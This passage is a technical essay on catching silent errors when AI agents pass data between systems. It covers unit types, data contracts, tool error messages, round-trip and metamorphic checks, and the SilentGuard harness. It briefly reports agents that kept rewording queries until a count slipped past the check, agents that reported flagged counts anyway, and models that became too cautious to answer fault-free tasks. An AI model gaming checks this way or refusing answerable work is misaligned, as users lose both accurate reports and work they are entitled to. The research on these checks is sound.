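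Closed lists work well if they are complete and each term has one meaning. In tests by Li and colleagues, listing the accepted terms in the schema was enough to end the silent failures on one parameter. A list can also cover the names of fields and parameters. By default, JSON Schema accepts fields that a schema does not define, and many web services also accept unknown parameters. Dip and colleagues sent misnamed filters to 15 services, for example `organism=human` to a biomedical database where the species belongs inside the search term. Ten services returned the unfiltered count with a success code for at least one wrong name. The others rejected unknown parameters with an error, which requires only the list of names a service already has.

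### How unit types work

In a language with unit types, programmers attach units to numbers, and the compiler (the software that turns source code into a runnable program) checks the units in every calculation. Andrew Kennedy developed much of the theory in the 1990s, and Microsoft's language F# adopted it in 2008. Here is a short F# program that tries to add two thruster firings, one in pound-seconds and one in newton-seconds:

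```
[<Measure>] type s
[<Measure>] type N
[<Measure>] type lbf

let first = 10.0<lbf s>
let second = 30.0<N s>
let total = first + second
```

The last line does not compile, for these reasons:

1. `first` has the unit lbf s, and `second` has the unit N s.
2. Addition requires both numbers to have the same unit, so the compiler needs lbf s = N s.
3. Cancelling the seconds leaves lbf = N. The program declares these as two separate units, so the equation has no solution and the compiler reports an error.

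Multiplication and division work with any units and combine them. The programmer can therefore fix the last line by multiplying `first` by a conversion factor, 4.45<N/lbf>. The pounds cancel, leaving 44.5 newton-seconds, and the total is 74.5 newton-seconds.

Kennedy proved in his 1996 doctoral thesis that a program that passes a type check on its units cannot make a dimension error, such as adding a length to a time, when it runs. Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, also proved that the choice of units does not affect how such a program behaves. For example, if a function takes lengths and returns an area, changing all the lengths from metres to centimetres makes the input numbers 100 times larger, and the output number must become 100² = 10,000 times larger, as its unit requires.

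The F# compiler checks units but not numbers, so it would accept a wrong conversion factor such as 0.445<N/lbf>. It also accepts a wrong formula if nobody has declared the unit of the result. *Avoiding Silly Mistakes with F# Unit of Measure* calculates a consultant's yearly income in pounds from a rate of $100 an hour, 32 hours a week and 47 weeks a year. The program should divide by the exchange rate of 1.45 dollars to the pound, which gives about 103,724 pounds, but it multiplies and gets 218,080. The code compiles, though the result's unit, dollar²/(pound year), strongly suggests a mistake. If the programmer had declared the result as pounds per year, the compiler would have reported an error.

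Scientists have long checked units on paper, but *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) notes that scientific programmers have not adopted formal checks. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020) suggests that one reason is the work of adding units to existing code. Such checks would catch many errors. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) cites a study that found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 robotics systems. It also cites a weather model in which an equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, which made the result a trillion times too small.

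### What happens when a number leaves the program

Unit types protect a value only inside the program. F#'s *Units of Measure*, a chapter of the language's specification, explains that units "play no role at runtime" because the compiler erases them after checking. If the program saves the first firing as JSON, the file contains only this:

```
{"impulse": 10.0}
```

A second program reads the 10.0 as a plain number. To give it a unit, the programmer multiplies it by one of that unit, as F# for Fun and Profit's *Units of measure* does with `1.0<foot>`. If the programmer writes `1.0<N s>`, the first program's 10 pound-seconds become 10 newton-seconds. Both programs compile without an error because each uses units consistently, and the mistake is in how the number passes from one to the other.

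The Mars Climate Orbiter's data went wrong at this kind of boundary. A compiler that checked units would have caught the error if the ground program's developers had declared its output in newton-seconds, as the interface specification required, because it would have rejected values in pound-seconds. But the developers had not followed the specification, and if they had declared the output in pound-seconds, the program would have compiled. Kennedy writes in Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#* that unit annotations and automatic checks would in all likelihood have prevented the accident, but this holds only if the developers would have declared the required unit.

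It is safer to write the unit into the file:

```
{"impulse": {"value": 10.0, "unit": "[lbf_av].s"}}
```

If a value carries its unit, the reading program can look up the unit, convert the value to newton-seconds, and stop if it does not recognise the unit. This works only if the unit comes from the source. If the target schema requires the unit "Fahrenheit" and a model fills in both the number and the unit, it can write an unconverted 18.5 with "Fahrenheit" as easily as 18.5 alone.

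### Standard units and data contracts

The code `[lbf_av].s` for pound-seconds comes from UCUM, the Unified Code for Units of Measure, a standard widely used in medicine. UCUM gives each unit a code and defines it in terms of a few base units, so software can calculate conversion factors and detect when no conversion exists. Its codes are stricter than everyday notation. Degrees Celsius are `Cel`, because `C` stands for the coulomb, a unit of electric charge. "G/L", which some laboratories write for billions of cells per litre, is a valid UCUM code but means gauss per litre, and the gauss measures magnetic fields. Software can catch this error by checking that the unit expresses a number of cells per volume, not just that the code exists.

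QUDT (Quantities, Units, Dimensions and Types) is an ontology of units. It gives each unit a web identifier and links it to its conversion factor and to the kinds of quantity it can measure. Software that uses QUDT can therefore distinguish quantities that share a unit, such as torque and energy, which can both be in newton-metres. F# would let a program add the two unless the programmer invented separate units.

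Neither standard records who supplies a value or what happens when it changes. Many companies use data contracts for this. A data contract is a written agreement between the team that produces data and the teams that use them, partly in a form that software can check. For the temperature field, it might contain:

```
field:    temp_f
type:     number
unit:     [degF]
range:    -80 to 140
meaning:  air temperature, average of the last ten minutes
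owner:    weather data team
changes:  new version number and 30 days' notice
```

Software can test each record against the type and range. It can also compare two versions of the contract and block a release that changes the unit without a new version number. But it cannot verify that the figure is a ten-minute average, or detect when the weather team changes the unit in the data without updating the contract.

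A contract could also fix a weakness in Larsen and Moghaddam's mediator, which keeps using a stored adapter as long as the two schemas stay the same. If the mediator also stored adapters under the contract's version number, a declared change of unit would force it to make a new one. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) recommends checking MCP servers' responses against a contract, advice based on 407 MCP-related bug reports from public projects.

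### Error messages that let an agent correct itself

When a check rejects a value, the agent needs enough information to find a better one. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts synthesis recipes for metal-organic polyhedra (cage-shaped molecules) from scientific papers. A language model first turns an ontology of chemical synthesis into MCP tools. An agent then reads the papers and can record data only through these tools, which check every entry against the ontology.

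In one example, a paper says that a mixture was "heated at 120 C for 12 h". The exchange goes as follows:

1. The agent calls the tool for temperatures with the value 120 and the unit "C".
2. The tool rejects the call. Its error message names the field `unit`, explains that the ontology does not permit "C", and lists the allowed values "degree Celsius" and "kelvin".
3. The agent calls the tool again with "degree Celsius", and the tool records the temperature.

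The list lets the agent choose the term that matches the paper, which models do well. Without it, the agent would have had to guess, like the agents that searched for security staff, and might have tried "°C", "Celsius" and "deg C" without success. The list does not prevent a wrong choice, though. If the agent had chosen "kelvin", the tool would have recorded a reaction at about −153 °C.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 30 papers with and without this feedback. Without it, the F1 for recipe steps fell from 0.843 to 0.572, mainly because the agent recorded fewer complete steps. Scores for the other three kinds of information barely changed. They switched off all the checks at once, including those for missing fields and step order, so the experiment does not show how much the lists of allowed values contributed. The scoring also favours the checks somewhat, because it counts a fact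 as missing if the agent recorded it in a form the fixed queries could not find.

Even with the checks on, 857 of the 5,082 details that the system recorded about recipe steps (17%) did not match the answer key. All 857 had passed the ontology's rules, though some may be harmless differences in wording, since the scoring required an exact match. Zhou and colleagues tested only one ontology, did not try the system in another field, and used models that are now old (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for reading and recording).

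Compiler errors can also serve as feedback. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an agent acts by writing code, and a compiler checks each piece before any of it runs. In one example, the agent has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model's code subtracts correctly but returns the text "remaining: 50". The compiler rejects the whole piece, so the balance is still 100 when the agent tries again. Without this check, the first attempt could have changed the balance before failing, and a second would have reduced it to zero.

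On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the model's code. The agent answered only 27.1% of the questions correctly, so most of its wrong answers presumably had the right type.

### Rules that stop unsafe prescriptions

In some settings it is better for software to give no answer than a doubtful one. Amazon Pharmacy provides an early example. Prescribers' directions often arrive as free text, such as "500 mg before procedure". A technician retypes them in a standard form, and a pharmacist checks the result. If the pharmacist sends it back for correction, this counts as a near-miss, meaning an error caught before it reached the patient.

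Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe a system called MEDIC that suggests directions to the technician. A small language model extracts the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. Software fills some gaps from a catalogue of medicines and puts the parts together. It makes no suggestion in any of these cases:

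- A part conflicts with the catalogue, for example the verb "apply" for a tablet.
- A part has more than one value.
- There is a dose but no verb, and the medicine requires one.
- There is no frequency.
- The medicine is a tablet or capsule, and there is no dose.

Experts reviewed suggestions for 1,200 past prescriptions and counted the errors that could have led to a near-miss. They compared MEDIC with a language model trained on 1.5 million pairs of original and corrected directions, which had no such rules. Amazon kept the actual numbers confidential and published only ratios. If MEDIC made 100 errors, the other model made about 151:

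| Prescriptions | MEDIC | Model without rules |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIC made a suggestion (about 80%) | 100 | 58 |
| The rules blocked a suggestion (about 20%) | 0 | 93 |
| All | 100 | 151 |

MEDIC was therefore the weaker model on the prescriptions it handled, and its advantage came entirely from the ones it refused. The rules were well targeted, since the other model made about 60% of its errors on these prescriptions, roughly a fifth of the total. Its confidence scores were misleadingly high in these cases, so they would have been a poor substitute for the rules. By the same figures, the larger model combined with MEDIC's rules would have made fewer errors than either system. The ratios are imprecise, however, and the 151 could plausibly be anything from 103 to 231.

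In live use, near-misses were 33% lower with MEDIC than with the pharmacy's previous system, which also combined rules with machine learning. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. Near-misses are errors that pharmacists caught, so the number would also fall if pharmacists trusted the new suggestions more and checked them less carefully.

The rules cannot catch every dangerous error. Pais and colleagues mention methotrexate, a drug that can kill a patient who takes a weekly dose every day. "Once daily" is a normal frequency, so the rule about missing frequencies would not flag it. Only a catalogue entry that gave the drug's frequency would reveal the conflict. A second function in MEDIC compares the technician's version with the prescriber's. In a test on past errors, it flagged 95.1%, but it did worse on verbs and dose forms, mainly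 because the catalogue was incomplete. It also performed differently in live use, partly because of data quality problems.

### When the declaration is wrong

A declaration can contain an error of its own, and software will then enforce the error. Allen gives an example with three declarations:

- yard = 3 feet
- foot = 0.3048 metres
- yard = 0.9 metres

The third declaration has a typo that makes a yard 0.9 metres. A program that uses it converts 100 yards to 90 metres, while a program that converts to feet first gets 91.44 metres. Allen's checker finds such conflicts before any program runs. It calculates 3 × 0.3048 / 0.9 = 1.016 and rejects the set because consistent declarations would give exactly 1.

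This works only because the declarations overlap. If the file contained only the third one, nothing would contradict it. Converting a value there and back would not reveal the error either, because the program multiplies by 0.9 and then divides by 0.9, so 100 yards become 90 metres and then 100 yards again.

A declaration can also become ambiguous when a definition changes. The United States adopted the modern foot in 1959 but kept an older one for surveying until the end of 2022, so "feet" in a schema can refer to either. The two differ by two parts per million, which does not matter for a building but causes an error of two metres in a map coordinate 1,000 kilometres from its origin.

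Closed lists cause errors when no option fits. Suppose a paper says that a reaction took place "at room temperature". If the tool requires a number and one of its two units, the agent must either leave the temperature out or invent one, such as 25 degrees Celsius. The invented value passes the check and looks like a measurement. An option such as "not stated" would avoid this, and "other" with a text field would accommodate terms that the list's designers did not foresee. But an agent may choose "other" whenever the right term takes effort to find. The share of "other" entries is worth monitoring, since a sudden rise suggests that the list is out of date.

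Programs rarely use separate types for distinctions such as gross and net. F# lets programmers declare their own units of measure, so they could define `grossUSD` and `netUSD` as separate units, and the compiler would refuse to add an amount in one to an amount in the other. But this helps only if the programmer knows whether a source supplies gross or net amounts.

### How much to declare

*Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* points out that software can infer most units from a few, so unit checks do not require a declared unit on every variable. In F#, for example, a function that adds the squares of two numbers needs no annotations, because the compiler infers that both inputs have the same unit and that the output has that unit squared. For a mediator, the most important declarations are therefore those for the fields where data enter and leave.

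Someone still has to find out what those fields mean. Turning the ontology into tools cost Zhou and colleagues $5.70 in model fees, and processing each paper cost $3.35. These figures leave out the years of work that chemists and computer scientists had already put into the ontology. Most companies have nothing comparable for their own data, and many use a language model because nobody has written the declarations.

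A full set of declarations would also remove much of the reason for using a model. If both systems declared their units, code lists and definitions, a conventional program could do most of the conversion, as the Context Interchange researchers showed in the 1990s. A model would still be useful for reading free text, suggesting which fields match and drafting declarations for a person to confirm.

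It makes sense to start with the fields where a silent error would do the most harm, such as amounts of money, doses, times and identifiers. Spending an hour to confirm a unit is worthwhile for a feed that runs every day, but probably not for a single question about last week's weather, where a user may reasonably accept an unchecked answer.

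## Checks that compare results with one another

Some checks compare results that should agree, such as a value before and after conversion or the answers to two related requests. These checks need neither a declaration nor a known correct answer.

### Round trips

A round trip converts a value to the target format and back, then compares the outcome with the original. If t is the forward conversion and b the way back, the check is b(t(x)) = x. For the Amsterdam temperature of 18.5 °C, it can go like this:

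| Forward conversion | `temp_f` | Way back | Outcome | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | 65.3 | Correct formula | 18.5 | Passes |
| Copied unchanged | 18.5 | Correct formula | −7.5 | Fails |
| Copied unchanged | 18.5 | Copied unchanged | 18.5 | Passes, though `temp_f` is wrong |
| Multiplied by 9/5, without adding 32 | 33.3 | Divided by 9/5 | 18.5 | Passes, though `temp_f` is wrong |
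| Correct formula | 65.3 | Copied unchanged | 65.3 | Fails, though `temp_f` is right |

The equation holds whenever b undoes t, whatever t does. A pass therefore shows that the original number can be recovered, but not that the converted number means the same thing. If one model writes both conversions, it will probably make the same mistake about the unit in each. A trusted formula for the reverse conversion avoids this, but anyone who has one could also use it for the forward one.

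Round trips are better at detecting lost or garbled content, and because they need no answer key, researchers can use them in many fields. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. Each task paired an edit with its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then merging them in date order. The model did the two halves in separate sessions, so it could not remember the original. Software then compared the content of the original and final documents. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg did not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g did.

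The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) scored 94.2% to 96.8% after one round trip and 71.5% to 80.9% after ten. Newer models probably lose less, since OpenAI's score after ten round trips rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4 16 months later.

A model that returned every document unchanged would score 100% on this test. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. In 93.8% of them the tested model had attempted the edit, but in 16.7% it had attempted only part of it. A partial edit is easier to undo, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

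Laban and colleagues also assume that a model is very unlikely to make an error and then exactly reverse it. That is reasonable for a garbled ledger entry but not for a unit error. In one of their tasks, the model has to convert a ledger to euros, and a model that changed only the currency symbol, then changed it back, would get full marks.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) provide evidence of how reliable a pass is. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logical formulas, then into English, then into formulas again. A solver, a program for logical problems, tested whether the two formulas were equivalent. Separately, a small language model compared the original rule with the English version. Across all their experiments, it flagged a change in meaning in 16.2% of the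 rules that passed the solver's test and 28.7% of those that failed. The small model makes mistakes, so both figures are rough, but a pass seems to lower the risk without removing it. For example, if the first formula leaves out a condition, the English version and the second formula will lack it too, so the two formulas can still match.

Correct translations can also fail a round-trip check. *Semantic Preserving Bijective Mappings for Expressions involving Special Functions* (2019) describes round trips between the typesetting language LaTeX and the algebra program Maple. For one family of functions, the input is an angle in the LaTeX notation but the sine of that angle in Maple. Each round trip adds another sine and inverse sine, so the text never returns to its original form even though the translation is correct. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also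 notes that round trips are not always a reliable guide to the quality of the forward translation.

### Control totals and reconciliation

A control total is a count or sum that software calculates on both sides of a transfer. Suppose three temperature readings of 18.5, 20.0 and 21.5 °C add up to 60. After conversion to Fahrenheit, they should add up to 60 × 9/5 + 3 × 32 = 204. If the mediator copies the first reading unchanged, they add up to only 157.2. The total also changes if a record disappears or arrives twice. This check requires the right conversion formula, so it cannot identify an undocumented unit. Amounts that should stay the same, such as invoices in one currency, need no formula.

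A total can be correct even when the data are grouped wrongly, such as when a billing account is mistaken for the customer. Totals for each customer would have revealed that mistake.

Reconciliation compares the two systems record by record, using a shared key such as the invoice number. It can find errors that cancel out in a total, for example if one invoice is 50 too high and another 50 too low. It takes more work than comparing totals and works only if the key means the same thing in both systems.

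Totals can also expose a wrong database query. The query that counted Jane's order twice reported $2,000 of spending on electronics, but her orders totaled only $1,000. A program could reject the $2,000 without knowing the right figure, since spending on one category cannot exceed total spending.

Engineers can use volume and surface area as control totals for three-dimensional designs. *An Automated Approach for the Discovery of Interoperability* (2020) repeatedly saved and reopened designs in STEP, a common exchange format. Both properties changed slightly and almost at random, and for one test part they settled by the third round. A check should therefore compare each version with the original, since comparing it with the previous version shows no change once the values have settled. The check also needs a tolerance for harmless rounding.

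### Comparison with an independent source

A source outside the transfer can reveal errors that were already in the data, as the Doppler measurements might have done for the Mars Climate Orbiter. For a weather feed, that source could be a thermometer at another station. The two readings will not match exactly, but if one is 18.5 °F and the other is 65 °F on the same June afternoon in Amsterdam, at least one is wrong.

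Database testers can run the same query on several products and compare the answers. *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (2020) traces this method to a 1998 proposal and points out that it works only if the products interpret the query in the same way. Their interpretations often differ. For example, 7/2 is 3 in SQLite but 3.5 in MySQL, and each answer is correct under that product's rules. The slides *finding bugs in database systems via query partitioning* (2020) quote the makers of CockroachDB, who could not use Postgres as a reference because its "slightly different semantics" made identical queries hard to write.

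The sources also need to be independent. Two weather services that buy their data from the same supplier will agree on the supplier's mistakes. Sending the same request twice is an even weaker check. Dip and colleagues found that it helped when a fault affected only the first call, raising task completion on ToolMaze from 39.9% to 60.4%. In their own tests, where the fault persisted, 74.4% of answers were wrong with the repeated request and 74.0% without it. On ToolMaze, repeating calls also duplicated a booking, payment or message more than twice per run.

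### Metamorphic relations

If no second source exists, software can vary the request and compare the answers. This comparison relies on a metamorphic relation, which must hold between the answers to related requests. For example, a program that finds the smaller of two numbers must give the same answer for (2, 3) as for (3, 2). A tester can check this without knowing that the answer is 2.

*Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs* (Segura, Parejo and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to web services. A search for albums on Spotify reported 21 matches with 20 results per page but 27 matches with 50 per page. Page size should not affect the number of matches, so at least one count was wrong. Spotify's developers traced the fault to a side effect of an earlier fix.

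Segura and colleagues describe six common kinds of relation:

| What must hold | Example |
|---|---|
| Same results in any order | Videos sorted by date or by rating |
| Same results in the same order | A search that states the default page size and one that leaves it out |
| The narrower search is part of the broader one | Videos from within 20 km and within 50 km of New York |
| No overlap | An artist's albums from 2012 and from 2014 |
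| The parts make up the whole | Short, medium and long videos, compared with all videos |
| Only the expected details differ | Two uploads with different descriptions |

The researchers planted 317 faults in four small services that students had written, and the relations exposed 302 of them. Eight of the 15 missed faults affected both answers being compared equally. The other seven made the service return either nothing or everything, regardless of the request.

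These seven resemble the silent empties and silent drops in commercial services. If a server ignores the distance from New York, it returns the same videos for 20 km and 50 km. The relation still holds, because every set is a subset of itself. Segura and colleagues therefore sometimes required the narrower search to return strictly fewer results, which works only if the true results differ. Li and colleagues' three-call probe relies on the same idea, since a filter that doesn't change the count has probably been ignored.

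Segura and colleagues ran 4,720 tests of 60 relations on Spotify and YouTube and found 11 faults, ten of which developers confirmed or other users reproduced. They repeated each failed test and counted only failures that recurred, because live data can change between two requests. They also mostly used searches with at most 50 results, because large services may return incomplete results to save time.

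Metamorphic relations can also test a converter. If the input rises by 10 °C, the output should rise by 18 °F. If a program just copies the number, its output rises by only 10, so this test catches an error that the round trip missed. The test does not catch a program that multiplies by 9/5 but forgets to add 32, because the output still rises by 18. Checking one known value, such as 0 °C = 32 °F, would expose that mistake. Both tests require someone to know the two units.

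Language models can help find good relations for a new service. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) presents a system in which several models propose relations and turn them into test programs. In trials on two real services, the system produced working tests that covered most operations. Many tests failed before they could compare anything because the service crashed or did not match its documentation, and these failures are useful to find but are not silent.

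### Splitting a query into parts

Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su presented a metamorphic test for databases at SPLASH (2020), a programming conference. It splits a query into parts that together should return the same rows as the whole. Citus Data's *Mining for logic bugs in the Citus extension to Postgres with SQLancer* (2020) explains the idea with apples. Suppose a table lists 100 apples:

| Query | Rows |
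|---|---|
| Apples that are red | 40 |
| Apples that are not red | 50 |
| Apples whose colour is missing | 10 |
| All apples | 100 |

The missing values need a separate query because of how SQL handles them. As Modern SQL's *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL* explains, a comparison with a missing value evaluates to unknown, and so does its negation. A query returns only rows for which its condition is true, so a query for red apples and a query for apples that are not red both omit an apple with no recorded colour. A check that used only these two groups would get 90 rows and raise a false alarm.

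If the combined results of the three parts differ from the result of the original query, the database has a bug. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2021) reports that the method helped find 175 bugs in products such as MySQL, SQLite and CockroachDB. Of these, 77 were logic bugs, which give a wrong answer without an error message. The method still finds bugs. In Wang's bug report on MySQL 8.0.43, a plain query returned two rows, but the three-part version returned only one.

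This test checks the database, not whether the query matches what the user meant. If a model misreads which people the user counts as inactive, a correct database still passes the test but returns the wrong people.

### SilentGuard's count identity

Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, which applies a similar check while an agent is working. It runs in the harness, the code around the model. For a count with two conditions, A and B, it tests whether

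N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

where N is the number of records the server reports. Suppose a catalogue has 120 records that meet A, of which 30 also meet B. The agent asks for "A and B", and the harness sends the other two queries itself:

| Server's behaviour | A and B | A and not B | Sum | A alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 90 | 120 | 120 | Passes |
| Ignores B | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | Fails |
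| Reports at most 5 records | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Fails |
| Treats "not B" as "B" | 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 | Fails, though 30 is right |
| Uses the wrong field for B | 45 | 75 | 120 | 120 | Passes, though 45 is wrong |

The last server splits the 120 records consistently but by the wrong property, so its answers fit together perfectly.

Negating only one condition is not enough. Suppose the catalogue has 400 records, 100 of which meet B, and the server ignores A. It returns 100 records for "A and B", 300 for "A and not B" and 400 for A alone. The first two counts add up to the third, so the check passes despite the error. The harness therefore also negates A. The server returns 100 records for "A and B", 100 for "not A and B" and 100 for B alone. The first two counts now add up to 200 instead of 100, so the check fails.

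SilentGuard uses the results as follows:

1. If a count passes, the harness gives it to the agent.
2. If it fails, the harness sends the request once more, in case the fault was temporary.
3. If it fails again, the harness removes the number and tells the agent to try another query or say that it cannot determine the count.
4. If the agent reports an unverified count anyway, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

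When a request returns a list, the harness checks that every record meets the filter, that none appears twice and that the length matches the reported total. It can also repeat the request with a different filter value, which should normally change the count if the filter works. For some tools, the harness has only rules learned from earlier correct replies, such as the usual type of a field. These rules can be wrong, so when a result breaks one, the harness still shows the result but adds a warning.

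Dip and colleagues also looked for silent faults in 15 public research services and found at least one in 11 of them. Ten ignored misnamed filters, three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, and some silently returned fewer records than requested. The largest error was at the chemical database ChEMBL, which returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times as many as it should have.

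### Judging, warning and blocking

To compare ways of using the check, Dip and colleagues gave agents 36 counting tasks on a catalogue of 400 artificial records. They introduced six kinds of fault, each of which affected every reply in a run. In some versions a second model judged each result, either with or without seeing the counts from the extra queries. The figures are averages for seven open models:

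| What happens to a suspect count | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Second model advises, without extra counts | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| Second model blocks, without extra counts | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Second model advises, with extra counts | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Second model blocks, with extra counts | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Harness warns | 70.1% | 86.3% |
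| Harness warns, and agent may abstain | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Blocking hardly helped without the extra counts, because the second model had no evidence of a fault. When it had the counts, it flagged 82.4% of the runs that had a fault. But when the second model could only advise, the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

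After a warning, the agents expressed less confidence, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned it, so they had not simply overlooked the problem. They seem to have treated a number as required, because a prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. With that prompt, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models, whereas with SilentGuard it was at most 3.7% for any model. Allowing the agents to abstain without giving them the check's evidence had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

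Removing the failed count also mattered. In a version that required a verified count but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. About half of these came from agents that kept changing the query until a count passed, then reported it.

Stronger models had the same problem. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulty runs without a check and in 0.5% with SilentGuard. When the models were told to run the check themselves, the rate was 4.5%, but the share of fault-free tasks they answered correctly fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they had become too cautious to answer.

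### The price of withholding answers

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. Across the six kinds of fault, the open models reported that the count could not be determined in 95.8% of runs. Correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from the fault in which the server misreads "not", because the original count is then right but the check fails.

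How much this costs depends on how often faults occur. Dip and colleagues combined their results for runs with and without faults to estimate the effect if a quarter of runs had one:

| Per 1,000 tasks, 25% with a fault | No check | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 900 | 670 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 24.6% | 3.3% |
| Wrong answers | About 221 | About 22 |
| Correct answers | About 679 | About 648 |

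On these figures, SilentGuard removes about 200 wrong answers and loses about 30 correct ones. That is a good trade-off for most purposes, but the estimate uses only faults that the count check was built to detect.

After finalizing the design, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. One fault made the server match word stems, so it also counted records with related words. This error was consistent across all queries, and the check never detected it.

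The study also tested automatic repair, in which the harness recalculates a failed count by another route. On the original faults, this produced 57.3% correct and 3.0% wrong answers, which was far more useful than abstaining. On the new faults, 102 of 216 answers were wrong, and the harness had marked 49 of those as verified, so a user would have had no reason to doubt them.

The check requires two extra queries for each condition, so a count with three conditions requires six. It sent 5.2 queries on average. Stopping at the first failure reduces this to 2.3 for faulty results and detects just as many of them, but a correct result still requires the full set. A faulty run took 18.9 seconds with SilentGuard and 9.2 seconds without it. The second model took longer, at 47.2 seconds per run.

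### Real services and the limits of exact checks

On nine real services, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Here the agents could recover because rejecting the wrong name prompted them to find the right one. Checking names against the published list worked just as well alone, with 21.0% wrong answers, so the count identity did not contribute to the improvement.

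Comparing results was more useful when the filter's name was right but its value was wrong. The nature database iNaturalist silently ignores dates in day/month/year format. When the documentation gave this format, 97.1% of answers were wrong without a check, and checking the name did not help. Changing the date and comparing the counts reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% were correct, and the agents abstained on most of the rest. Four of the seven remaining wrong answers passed the check because the live total changed slightly between the two queries, making the filter appear to work.

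Dip and colleagues then examined 60 wrong answers that agents had given on services with a written query language. The count identity would have caught only eight. In 14 cases the agent had dropped a condition and sent a query with only one term. In the other 38 it had written a self-consistent query that did not match the question, for example by searching for plain words instead of using the right field, and the server had answered that query as written.

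The identity also assumes that every record either meets a condition or does not. Missing values would break it, as they do for apples with no recorded colour. SilentGuard does not use the three-part split. The identity held for all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small sample.

In a classification of 84 documented operations in 13 public services, 61 allowed some kind of exact check, including all 43 searches and lists but only 5 of the 16 operations that look up a single item by its identifier. A weather reading is often such a lookup. If the server returns 18.5 under a Fahrenheit label, there are no parts to add up and no filter to change, so the harness would need a reading from another source to check it against.

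## Review by a second model or by a person

When no exact check is available, a second model or a person can read the translation and judge whether it makes sense. What this reviewer can detect depends largely on what it receives. Take the weather record in which a mediator has copied 18.5 unchanged into `temp_f`:

| The reviewer receives | What it can infer |
|---|---|
| The translated record | 18.5 °F is a possible temperature, though odd for Amsterdam in June |
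| Also the source record | `temperature_celsius` was 18.5 too, so the mediator did not convert it |
| Also the user's request | Whether the record is for the right city and day |
| Also the documentation | Conventions that the field names omit, such as averaging over ten minutes |
| Also access to both systems | The results of its own test queries |

A second model can catch an error if the first model overlooked evidence. But if the evidence was missing, a reviewer with the same information has the same limit as the mediator, as with the identical price lists in dollars and yen. This may be why the second model that Dip and colleagues tested changed little until it received extra counts.

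### How many alarms are false

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 records, of which 1% are wrong. It catches 80% of the wrong ones and falsely flags 10% of the right ones:

| Records | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Right | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The silent error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, but only 8 of the 107 alarms are real. Having a person check every alarm is still far less work than having them check all 1,000 records. If software rejects flagged records automatically, it discards 99 correct ones to stop 8 wrong ones. The same reviewer's alarms are much more reliable when errors are common. If 10% of the records were wrong, it would raise 80 true alarms and 90 false ones.

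### Models that review database queries

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SQL-BUGs*, tested how well models recognise wrong SQL queries. They collected 1,019 correct and 999 wrong queries that several systems had written for questions from BIRD. Each model received the question, the database schema and the query, and had to decide whether the query was right. The six models, all from 2024, were correct 75.2% of the time on average. Four of them did as follows:

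| Model | Accuracy | Wrong queries flagged | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 85.3% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.8% | 67.3% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 86.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 82.3% | 39.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini had the same accuracy, but GPT-4o caught more errors and raised more than twice as many false alarms. About half of the queries in this test were wrong, so 73% of GPT-4o's alarms were correct. If only 1% of the queries had been wrong, fewer than 3% of its alarms would have been correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

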